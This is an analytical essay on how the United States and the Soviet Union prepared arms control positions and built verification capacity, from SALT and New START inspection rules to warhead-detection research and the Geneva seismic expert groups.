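Nixon's Verification Panel grew from a group on monitoring into the main forum for all the technical questions in SALT. Kissinger chaired it, and the attorney general attended along with senior people from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs, ACDA and the CIA. At one meeting the panel asked the CIA for a map showing what a missile defence around each capital would protect, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*. A working group under the panel did most of the analysis. Philip Odeen, who chaired the working group from 1971, said that he ran several such groups, mainly to keep the bureaucracy busy, but that this one did serious work.

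A separate backstopping committee answered the delegation's routine questions, and harder ones went up to the panel. In May 1970, for example, Kissinger called a meeting to discuss issues Smith had raised in a telegram from Vienna (Office of the Historian, *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*). The Carter administration kept this division of labour. In his 1977 memo *SALT Backstopping*, Brzezinski put ACDA's deputy director in charge of daily support for the delegation and left the policy papers to another group.

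The preparation helped in 1972, when Kissinger was negotiating in Moscow. His aides sent questions to Washington that needed answers within two to four hours, and Odeen's staff had already analysed the same issues. Meanwhile, the delegation in Helsinki noticed a problem that an improvised team might well have missed. A tentative deal on the size of missile silos would accidentally have stopped the United States from deploying MIRVs.

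The panel gave Kissinger good analysis, but it had little control over how he used it, and he also negotiated outside the system. From January to May 1971 he held secret talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Smith, the chief negotiator, learned of the resulting breakthrough two days before Nixon announced it.

Under George H. W. Bush, the formal committee on arms control had become too large to be useful, so Arnold Kanter of the National Security Council staff brought together a few officials of roughly assistant secretary rank. The group was known as the Ungroup because it did not officially exist. Most of its members stayed for the whole administration.

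Bush ordered a review of arms control policy in early 1989. On 15 June his advisers met to discuss mobile missiles, spare missiles and air-launched cruise missiles, on which he needed to consider alternatives, according to a memo in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1989–1992, Volume XXXI, START I, 1989–1991*. On 19 June, two days before the START talks resumed, he approved the American positions, including counting rules (the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the same volume). Bush still heard about disagreements. Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, attached to one set of recommendations a memo with the defense secretary's own views (Scowcroft, in *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*).

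Susan Koch, who worked on arms control under Bush, credits the Ungroup with START II, which the two governments signed less than 18 months after START. She adds that the work on START II could build on ten years of work on START and on the euphoria of the first days of an independent Russia. An academic history, *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), argues that in START the American idea of strategic stability prevailed over the Soviet one, rather than the two sides reaching a compromise. Good preparation may have contributed to that, but so did the Soviet Union's economic decline.

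### The Soviet side

In Moscow, a Politburo commission known as the Big Five did a similar job. It brought together the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, the Central Committee and the defence industry. A lower-level group drafted papers for it. Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov describe the system in their 1995 book *The Big Five*.

Soviet diplomats knew far less about their own country's weapons than American diplomats did about theirs. During SALT I, General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside and said there was no need to discuss Soviet military details in front of the Soviet civilians. The journalist John Newhouse tells this story in *Cold Dawn*, his 1973 history of the talks. The delegations worked largely from American figures for Soviet forces. Without their own military's data, Soviet civilians could not work out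 how a proposed limit would affect their country, so the generals had great influence over that assessment.

The Soviet system also coped badly with surprises. In March 1977 Carter's team brought Moscow a proposal for much deeper cuts than the two sides had agreed in 1974. The team had not warned the Soviet government, and David Aaron, Carter's deputy national security adviser, recalled that the question of doing so got about "two seconds' consideration". Over lunch, the Americans talked about resuming work in Geneva within days. Vladimir Semyonov, the chief Soviet negotiator, had heard the proposal only that morning and replied that he had no instructions. His government rejected the proposal within hours. Aaron later thought the United States should have tested the idea first.

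Ten years later, American officials had learned to pay attention to who attended the talks. Allen Holmes, a senior official under Secretary of State George Shultz, said Shultz took the presence of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, as a sign that the two sides could make progress that day.

### Working out what the terms would do

Suppose a country has 400 land missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with four each, and 60 bombers. A proposed treaty would limit it to 1,550 warheads. Bombers can carry different loads, so the negotiators have to agree on how many warheads to count for each one.

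| Weapon | If a bomber counts as one | If a bomber counts as eight |
|---|---|---|
| 400 land missiles | 400 | 400 |
| 240 submarine missiles | 960 | 960 |
| 60 bombers | 60 | 480 |
| Total | 1,420 | 1,840 |

With the same forces, the country could add 130 warheads under the first rule but would have to remove 290 under the second. It could meet the second rule by giving up 37 bombers or 73 submarine missiles, or by taking some warheads off the submarine missiles. Cutting each submarine missile to three warheads would not be enough, since the total would still be 1,600.

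The government needs to know this before talks begin because each solution takes weapons from a different service. If the air force and the navy have not settled which of them would give up weapons, the delegation cannot say whether it accepts the rule. The same arithmetic shows how much the delegation can concede. The country could keep all its forces if a bomber counted as three, for a total of 1,540, but not if it counted as four. Officials should also make the same calculation for the other side. A rival with only 20 bombers would see its total rise by 140 between the two rules, compared with 420 for this country, and might well insist on the higher count per bomber.

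New START counted each bomber as one warhead. *Beyond New START* (Albertson and Sokov, 2023) reports that the American total in September 2022 was, by coincidence, also 1,420, from a somewhat smaller force.

A treaty can count things other than warheads. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* from an earlier session in 1969, the Joint Chiefs' representative worried about throw-weight, the load a missile can lift, for which nobody had found a good solution. Governments have sometimes argued about numbers before defining what they were counting. In the early 1960s, American officials debated at length how many inspections a test ban would need each year, but Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, said they never discussed what an inspection would consist of.

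Other terms need scientists to assess them. During talks on the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, American negotiators sent proposed terms to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Scientists estimated how long Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb under different combinations of limits. They also checked whether a redesigned reactor would produce much less plutonium, and whether inspectors could confirm that Iran was complying. Delegations could then compare packages by their overall effect instead of negotiating each limit separately.

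The laboratories could help quickly because the government already employed their staff to work on nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Christopher Ford, a former head of arms control at the State Department, says in *An Old Guy's Advice for Staffers and Emerging Leaders in Arms Control* (2025) that ordinary staff do not need to be deep technical experts, since they can call on the laboratories, but they do need to know enough to ask the right questions.

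### The stalemate of the early 1980s

If governments can prepare positions while talks are stopped, they should develop some useful ideas during a long stalemate. The years from about 1980 to 1985 are a reasonable test, although delegations met between 1981 and 1983.

*Life After New START* (Albertson, 2025) describes a period when American experts argued over arms control in many workshops and articles but reached little consensus. Some wanted to revive SALT, some wanted more weapons, and others thought arms control was finished. Scowcroft complained in 1981 that people were agreeing on abstractions without deciding what they wanted arms control to achieve. Albertson still finds useful advice in these debates. Richard Burt, later the chief START negotiator, suggested asking arms control to do less, and the former diplomat George Kennan proposed a simple 50% cut in all nuclear forces.

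Some of the period's proposals shaped later treaties. In November 1981 Ronald Reagan offered to cancel new American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if Moscow scrapped its own. Six years later the INF Treaty eliminated both sides' intermediate-range missiles. Kennan had suggested halving strategic arsenals, and this became the stated goal of the START talks, though not through the uniform cuts he wanted.

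In July 1982 Paul Nitze, the American negotiator on intermediate-range missiles, and his Soviet counterpart worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have limited the missiles instead of abolishing them. Nitze had gone beyond his instructions, and neither government accepted it. Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space, announced in 1983, obstructed START because Moscow insisted until September 1989 on linking a START agreement to limits on missile defences. Nitze spent part of those years trying to fit Reagan's hopes for missile defence into a workable arms control policy. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, gives this effort some credit for the advances of 1985 to 1988.

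Reagan's administration had plenty of ideas but could not agree on them. Holmes recalled that the defense secretary and the CIA director objected even to calling the team that met the Soviet foreign minister in January 1985 a delegation, because the word suggested negotiations. Shultz had spent much of 1984 winning the argument that there should be talks at all.

The rival account is that NATO's strength brought Moscow back to the talks. Ford (2024) argues in *Leveraging Strength into Peace* that the INF Treaty was possible because NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new missiles and went ahead in 1983 despite fierce protests. Ford believes that Russia and China have no reason to negotiate today because they expect to do well without arms limits, and that the United States should build up its forces to change that.

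The timing partly supports Ford. The Soviet delegation walked out when the missiles arrived in late 1983, but Moscow agreed to new talks in January 1985, two months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Pressure may have helped restart the talks. But the two sides reached a treaty only under Gorbachev, and Albertson points out that neither Russia nor China has a comparable leader now. He also doubts that American industry could repeat the build-up of the 1980s.

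The two accounts mainly disagree about why Moscow became willing to bargain, and preparation was still necessary under either one. Washington had held a clear position on intermediate-range missiles for more than three years by the time Gorbachev wanted a deal. Much more remained unsettled on strategic weapons, and START took until 1991.

### The role of Congress

Since the Senate can block a treaty, a position agreed only among the president's departments is incomplete. Smith warned in 1969 that talks might begin before anyone had consulted Congress, and that some members would react badly if six months of study had produced only a list of possibilities. Later administrations briefed senators during negotiations. In November 1977 the secretary of state and the chief negotiator testified in secret about SALT II to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which released a censored transcript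 the following May as *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

Congress also pays for the weapons that a president might trade away. In February 1990 Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner told Bush that the rest of his programme of new strategic weapons would not survive in Congress without a major arms control breakthrough. A month later Bush proposed to Gorbachev that they eliminate mobile missiles with multiple warheads. With New START, by contrast, Republican senators insisted on a commitment to modernise American nuclear forces, and Obama gave it.

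Robert Soofer, a Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, wanted a similar bargain before the next talks. In the Atlantic Council's *Before embarking on arms control talks, Biden needs a nuclear deal*, he suggested that Joe Biden accept a new sea-launched nuclear missile and prepare to put more warheads on existing missiles. In return, Republicans would support Biden's efforts to replace New START. Soofer favoured more nuclear weapons anyway, but his argument about timing does not depend on that. If the White House and Congress disagree about how many weapons the country needs, the delegation cannot know which limits Congress would approve. The drawback is that the delegation can no longer offer to give up weapons that have been promised to senators.

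In his chapter of a study with Sokov, Albertson proposes letting senators help set the terms of the next negotiation and promising them the full negotiating record in advance. He admits this carries risks for the executive branch but thinks they are manageable. His proposal also requires senators who know the subject. When Richard Lugar and Jon Kyl left the Senate in January 2013, Lieberman, in *Nuke Brain Drain in the Senate*, already worried that too few remained.

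### Positions that go stale or leak

Positions prepared in advance often do not last. The next administration dropped the 1968 proposal, although several people who had worked on it stayed on to prepare its replacement. Carter's team set aside limits that Gerald Ford had agreed with Leonid Brezhnev. Albertson wants the United States to have a concrete proposal ready, but also to discard many of the ideas it has collected over the past two decades, including deeper cuts. He accepts that nobody can fix the details in advance, because they depend on the forces each side has at the time.

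The analysis behind a position stays useful longer than the position itself. If the country in the example above bought 20 more bombers, an official could redo the table in a few minutes. It would take much longer to find out from scratch how each service would respond, what the intelligence agencies could monitor and which terms the Senate had resisted before. A government that keeps this knowledge up to date can replace an old proposal fairly quickly if its leaders know what they want.

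Leaks are harder to prevent, because preparing a position well takes many people. If the other side learns what a delegation would settle for, it can wait for that offer. Aaron remembered the formal SALT process as full of leaks, which gave Kissinger a reason for his secret channel. Bush's advisers also kept the group small when they prepared his unilateral nuclear cuts in 1991.

Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, found a workable compromise. He exchanged unofficial papers with Dobrynin and kept only two copies of each in the State Department. Experts could discuss the issues, but most never saw the papers. Vance kept the president, the defense secretary and the national security adviser informed, so they had agreed before a text reached the rest of the government. Thomas McNamara, who drafted many of the American replies, believed that SALT II would not have been finished in Carter's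 term without this channel.

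## Verification tools and how long they take to build

A delegation can safely offer only limits that its own government knows how to check. Trained inspectors can be ready within months, but a device that confirms a warhead is real without revealing its design was still unfinished in 2023, after more than twenty years of research. New START, the most recent working system, used almost no new instruments.

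### How New START's rules worked

The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The official *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate, explains that negotiators added the limit of 800 during the talks. They wanted to stop either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

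Each government declared its forces, and the other checked parts of the declaration without trying to count the whole force. *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the main measures. Every six months the two sides exchanged figures for each type of weapon and each base. In 2022 Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers with 1,549 warheads, one warhead below the limit.

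Notifications kept these figures up to date. Each government had five days to report removing a missile from its silo. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so the other side knew when to look with its satellites. According to the State Department, the two governments exchanged more than 2,200 notifications in roughly the first year. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. That ban lapsed with the treaty in February 2026.

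Satellites cannot see how many warheads are on a missile, so the treaty gave each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were for places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, or sites where the owner had destroyed or converted weapons. An inspection of a missile base went as follows:

1. At least 32 hours before landing, the inspecting side announced that a team was coming, without naming the base.
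2. Within four hours of landing, the team named the base.
3. The host had up to 24 hours to take the team there.
4. At the base, the host handed over a list of the exact number of warheads on each missile.
5. The team chose one missile. The host covered its warheads, and the inspectors counted the bumps under the cover.
6. If there were more bumps than warheads on the list, the extra object might be a decoy or a piece of equipment. The host could ask the inspectors to confirm with a neutron detector that it was not nuclear.

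The host therefore had at most a day to correct anything at the chosen base, and it did not know which missile the team would pick.

New START needed these visits more than START had because it counted the warheads actually on each missile, which inspectors had to check in person. START had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START still used a fixed number for bombers because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them, so an actual count would have been zero.

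START had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and New START allowed 18. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each New START inspection covered more, and that Russia had fewer sites left to visit. Both sides used all 18 inspections in the first year. They stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

### What ten spot checks can find

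If 10% of a country's missiles carry more warheads than it has declared, an inspector who picks a missile at random has a 90% chance of picking one with a correct declaration. The chance that ten independent inspections all find correct declarations is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of finding at least one false declaration is about 65%. More generally, if a share *p* of the missiles is misdeclared, the chance that *n* independent inspections find at least one false declaration is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

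| Share misdeclared | One year (10 inspections) | Two years (20) | Five years (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose missiles at random and always notice an extra warhead, and that the host cannot remove it before they arrive. If inspectors miss one extra warhead in five, the chance of 65% falls to 57%. If the host can correct any missile within the 24 hours, the chance falls close to zero, so short notice matters a great deal. The formula also allows inspectors to pick the same missile twice, but in a force of 400 missiles, ruling out repeats raises the chance only to 66%.

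The chance of detection also depends on where the misdeclared missiles are. If they are all at one of ten equal-sized bases, inspectors who visit every base once a year are certain to find one. If the owner spreads the same missiles evenly across the bases, the chance returns to about 65%, but more commanders and crews have to know about the cheating.

If a country with 500 missiles put one extra warhead on 50 of them, inspectors would have a 65% chance of catching it within a year. If it instead put five extra warheads on each of ten missiles, assuming they had room, the chance would drop to 18%. Either way, the country would exceed a limit of 1,550 warheads by about 3%, which the United States would probably not consider militarily significant. A much larger violation would usually involve more missiles and be easier to find.

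Spot checks cannot find missiles at a secret base, because inspectors could visit only sites that the country had declared at some point. Satellites and other intelligence have to find those. Inspections do make cheating at known bases risky, so a country that wants to cheat has to build something new, which satellites might notice.

### Instruments for future treaties

In March 2021 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, sent Congress a Nuclear Verification Plan. It sorted possible tools into three groups by how much they would reveal about a weapon. GAO's auditors reviewed the plan and interviewed 43 people: 13 officials, 22 representatives of the laboratories and sites developing the tools, and eight outside experts. The laboratory staff know the technology best, but they have an interest in its funding.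 NNSA rated how mature each tool was and called the ratings approximate.

| Group | What it does | Examples | State in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Confirms that an object is not nuclear | New START's neutron detector, a commercial gamma-ray detector, seals that show tampering | Largely proven |
| Additional | Confirms that an object is a warhead, or that its explosives are gone, mostly from the radiation it gives off | A device that compares radiation signatures, detectors for high explosives | From low to high maturity; NNSA expected some to be ready by 2025 |
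| Stretch | Sends neutrons or X-rays into a weapon to tell its type or trace its parts | NNSA had ideas but had not chosen devices | Low maturity; 5 to 10 more years |

NNSA and the laboratories tried out the baseline tools in a 2021 exercise and concluded that they were ready for a likely successor to New START.

Confirming that an object is not a warhead is fairly easy, because inspectors only have to check with a neutron detector that it emits no unusual radiation. This is often enough for a treaty that limits the number of warheads, where a country would cheat by passing off real warheads as something else. Inspectors can count every suspicious object as a warhead unless the host shows that it is not. If a treaty requires countries to dismantle warheads, a country could cheat by handing over fakes and keeping the real ones. Inspectors then have to confirm that an object is a real warhead,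 and the features that prove it are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, is developing a device called the Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System. It records the gamma rays from a known warhead, then checks whether an inspected object gives off substantially the same pattern. Inspectors see neither pattern, because the device encrypts both and the host country holds the key. The host has to be sure that the device reveals nothing beyond the result of the comparison. The inspectors have to be sure that the host has not rigged the device, and they need some reason to believe that the first warhead was real. NNSA officials told GAO that methods of protecting the secret information were still at an early stage.

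The device must also be safe to use next to high explosives. Between 2011 and 2018, NNSA tested measurement tools on American weapons at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and takes apart its warheads. Laboratory staff said they learned from these tests how hard it would be to convince another country that the tools were safe.

Even close allies have made slow progress. The Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers fifteen years of joint work on warhead verification, starting in 2000. Researchers are also looking for ways to verify dismantlement without measuring the warhead itself. Sandia National Laboratories' *Confirming dismantlement of nuclear warheads while protecting sensitive information* describes a team that looks for radioactive traces in materials from the non-nuclear parts of a dismantled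 weapon.

### Money and test facilities

NNSA has paid for this work through two offices, one for early research and one for bringing tools closer to use. GAO obtained figures for their spending on verification projects, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Early research | Later development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| 2018 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| 2019 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
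| 2020 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| 2022 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 23.7 |

Early research received no funding in 2020, when the United States was talking to Russia about a successor to New START that might have covered shorter-range nuclear weapons, which existing tools were least able to verify. Total funding was almost six times as high two years later, but one year of higher funding cannot make up for earlier delays on devices that take five or ten years to develop. NNSA later asked for money to train more verification experts and build a shared test facility for advanced tools.

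The overall nonproliferation budget has fallen recently. Congress provided $2.58 billion for 2024 and $2.40 billion for 2025. The administration asked for $2.28 billion for 2026, while seeking 29% more for nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Energy (2025). Figures from the Exchange Monitor (2026) imply that Congress approved about $2.37 billion for 2026, and that the administration wanted 1% more for 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, some members of Congress still brought up proposed cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff, though they may have meant cuts to particular programmes.

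These totals are a poor guide to spending on verification because they also cover work such as securing radioactive material and responding to nuclear terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* lists $2.49 billion for the whole account in 2023, and the verification projects of 2022 cost about 1% of that amount. NNSA could therefore double or end its verification work with little effect on the total.

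### The slowest tool sets the date

Verifying a limit usually requires several things. Suppose inspectors take six months to train, procedures take a year to agree and a new detector takes eight years to develop. If all the work starts at the same time, the limit becomes verifiable after eight years, and hiring twice as many inspectors would not bring that date forward.

| What a treaty would limit | Slowest requirement | When it could be ready |
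|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and the warheads on them | Inspectors and agreed procedures | Within months |
| All warheads, including those in storage | Access to storage sites, and perhaps a device to confirm real warheads | NNSA forecast 2025 for some devices; access depends on the other side |
| Each type of warhead separately | A device that can tell the types apart | 2026 to 2031 on the 2021 plan's estimate |

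The last date was probably optimistic, since NNSA had still not chosen the devices two years into the plan.

The State and Defense Departments disagreed about what the middle row requires. State Department officials told GAO that a successor to New START would probably use the same measures, without more advanced technology. Defense Department officials thought that verifying warheads in storage would require additional techniques. If the Defense Department is right, the United States had been seeking a limit that it could not yet fully verify.

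Spending more on research in advance can shorten the delay but would not remove all of it. NNSA officials said they could not finish a tool until negotiators had settled how inspectors would use it. Much of the research would be useful with more than one country, and the same officials knew of no technical problem unique to China.

Negotiators can also let a treaty take effect before every verification tool works, instead of waiting for a tool or leaving a weapon out. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and a factory at Votkinsk in the Ural Mountains had assembled both. American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched what came out. They were supposed to use a large X-ray machine, CargoScan, to check that railcars carrying SS-25s did not contain SS-20s. The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, but CargoScan did not start operating until 21 March 1990.

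Until then, the inspectors relied on other checks. In March 1990 the two sides argued over whether the machine was ready, and a missile left the factory during the dispute. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the dispute a rare low point for the agreement. The treaty survived, so a missing tool need not delay everything, but for almost 22 months the United States could not use a check it considered critical.

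### The On-Site Inspection Agency

The United States had very little experience with inspections when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. The main existing agreement that allowed inspections covered large military exercises in Europe, and American officers had carried out one under it that year, according to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. Less than seven months after the signing, American teams were inspecting Soviet missile bases.

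The *On-Site Inspection Agency and INF Treaty Chronology* records how the United States built its inspection agency for the treaty. A military task force began planning a week before the treaty was signed. Reagan ordered the agency created on 15 January 1988, and its first 40 staff started work on 8 February. From mid-April they held full-scale mock inspections at 31 American sites in the United States and Europe. The first team reached Moscow on 1 July, and by 29 August the agency had completed 133 inspections.

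The staff had expected even less time to prepare. According to *Critical Months, Intense Preparations*, they arrived at a large vacant office knowing that inspections might begin in under 90 days. They had to open field offices, recruit and train inspectors, buy equipment and write the plans. The Senate took longer to approve the treaty than some had predicted. About a month before inspections began, the general in charge, Roland Lajoie, told a reporter, "I think we're ready to go" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*).

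The agency could move this fast because the armed forces already employed the people it needed. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) describes officers who had served in American missile units or as military attachés in the Soviet Union. A few had helped with the treaty negotiations. The first team leaders spoke Russian and had commanded small units, and they helped choose everyone else. The work was largely counting and measuring missiles and watching the other side destroy them. Staff could practise this at American bases without Soviet help, and the two governments could correct the procedures later, as they did in a long agreement signed in December 1989.

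New instruments needed much more Soviet cooperation. American officials had to ship CargoScan to the factory and test it there. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, put up a building and agree to the operating rules.

Even a simpler device took more than a year. The treaty let inspectors use neutron detectors at former SS-20 bases to check whether a closed canister held an SS-25, with one warhead, or an SS-20, with three. The inspectors first had to measure real missiles for comparison, which they did in the summer of 1989, and the two sides agreed on detailed procedures that December (*Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*). If a later reading differed from the comparison measurement by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, so they did not depend on the detector alone.

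The INF Treaty was also easier to verify than a treaty with a numerical limit. It banned a whole class of missiles, so having even one after the elimination deadline was a violation. And the new agency had the president's support and a clear deadline, which inspection planners rarely have between treaties.

The case is still good evidence that a determined government can assemble inspectors quickly. A government with little money between treaties might therefore do better to protect its slow research on instruments than to keep a large force of inspectors. But it would have fewer experienced inspectors to help draft the next treaty than the New START delegations had.

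Once the agency existed, it could prepare for treaties before governments had signed them. In May 1990, for example, George H. W. Bush told it to plan for START and for a treaty on tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe. Willford reports that the staff grew from 241 at the end of 1990 to 517 a year later, and that the agency held about 100 mock inspections before the European treaty took effect. In 1998 it became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which later ran the New START inspections.

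### When inspections reveal too much

Governments also reject some forms of verification because the information could harm them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but the same information may help a rival find targets or weaknesses. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures one side and is still safe for the other. Otherwise, the two may keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the two superpowers in the Cold War.

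New START worked partly because its inspections revealed little dangerous information. Satellites had already shown each side where the other's missile silos were. Inspectors saw covered warheads on one missile, travelled with escorts and could not choose a base until they had landed. A government could temporarily exempt a base that it was using for an unrelated military operation.

Stored warheads are much harder to inspect on these terms. A 2017 United Nations study cited by GAO estimated that Russia had 46 storage sites. Russia often moves warheads between facilities, disguising the shipments as ordinary road and rail traffic. A list of warhead locations would help Washington verify a limit, but Washington could also use it to choose targets. Many of Russia's shorter-range missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and Russia often keeps both kinds of weapon at the same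 base, so inspectors looking for nuclear warheads would see conventional forces as well. The United States stores its warheads at far fewer sites, so Moscow would probably complain that it had to accept more visits.

Better instruments can ease this conflict. A device that shows only whether an object matches a known warhead gives inspectors the answer they need while protecting most of the design. Research can therefore make a government willing to accept an inspection it would otherwise refuse, which is one way capacity can affect political will.

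Laboratory staff told GAO they doubted that the United States or Russia would ever let the other's inspectors into its weapons research and production plants. Former negotiators said that Russia had long disliked using technical devices for verification, although joint work between the two countries' laboratories had once reduced its resistance.

The level of access a government considers safe also changes with its leaders. The United States had proposed on-site inspections for more than 30 years before the INF Treaty, and a dispute over how many to allow was one reason the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests. In the INF Treaty, Gorbachev accepted hundreds of inspections and a permanent American team outside a missile factory. He probably thought that letting Americans in was less dangerous, and a deal more valuable, than his predecessors had believed. New technology does not explain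 the change, since the most advanced instrument at that factory did not work until two years later.

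## Contacts and joint experiments while talks are stopped

A government can develop a detector on its own, but it cannot make a rival believe the readings. While talks are stopped, specialists from both sides can test equipment together and agree on what the results mean, so that negotiators later start from the same facts. The two sides can also use these contacts to exchange messages, and a change in what the other side's officials say may show that their government is becoming ready to bargain.

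The most complete example is the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismologists met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 and designed much of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An earlier attempt by scientists went badly.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. Underground explosions were the main difficulty, because a deep one may release no radioactive debris and be detectable only by its seismic waves. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion in 1957, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996).

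The delegates accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upward. In an earthquake, some stations should record a downward movement first. Stations can detect this direction only if the signal is clear, so identifying smaller explosions takes more stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land, which its designer expected to identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. The remaining 10% would need inspections, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American).

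This agreement lasted less than five months. The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958. In January its negotiator told the Soviet delegation that, based on the new data, there seemed to be ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size as the experts had thought. The network would therefore be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. American physicists then presented a theory that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would send out a signal up to 300 times weaker. When another group of experts met in late 1959, they could not agree on a joint statement, and each delegation attached its own.

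Nobody built the network, and no treaty used it. Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have performed about ten times better than what the United States was requesting by 1963. In 1959, a U.S. government seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the real number was close to zero.

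### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996

Governments kept sending seismologists to occasional meetings in Geneva. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after a meeting in July 1973 that such meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. The Geneva disarmament conference created the resulting group on 22 July 1976, and Console was one of its Italian members.

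The mandate was to specify an international system for detecting, locating and helping to identify seismic events. The system needed a global network of stations, communication links, and centres to process the data. Diplomats would still decide whether to ban tests. American experts came to the first session that August, and Soviet and British experts joined within a year.

The group published its first design in March 1978. Each station would routinely send a short summary of every signal it detected, giving the arrival time, strength and frequency. It would send the full recording only on request, because the communications of the time could not carry so much data. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that this design became the basis of today's system. They worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, and Ringdal was the group's secretary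 for all twenty years, so they are not neutral judges of its importance. The group then ran three worldwide tests.

| Test | Dates | Participation | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Summaries only | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Summaries and full recordings | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
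| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 133 stations in 60 countries by the end | Continuous data from the main stations, recordings from others on request | Arlington |

The 1984 test was the first to regularly use the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication network, according to a Conference on Disarmament document. The test showed that stations needed better equipment and more uniform procedures.

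The 1991 test revealed more serious faults, according to the group's own report (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Messages generally arrived in the right format, but about a fifth of the 65,000 signal reports were late. The centres found no matching earthquake or explosion for more than half of the reported signals. Only about 40% of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four centres. Africa and South America had few stations. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the lists included many small European quarry blasts.

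Because of these failures, the group decided that a real system should have one data centre. It also needed better software for matching signals to events. The usual programs started with a trial location and searched for combinations of signals that fitted it. In 1989 Ringdal and Kværna had developed a method that starts with a grid of points on the map. For each point, the program calculates when a signal from there would reach each station. If enough stations recorded something at the right times, it reports an event at that point. The 1995 test used a version of this method extended to the whole globe.

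Members of the group could also see political change there. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move slowly, and Soviet experts had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva for many years. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador, Viktor Israelyan, suddenly spoke in favour of exchanging full recordings, which had been contentious. The following May a Soviet delegation visited NORSAR, including Viktor Mikhailov, who later became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Chinese experts had made their first visit in September 1986.

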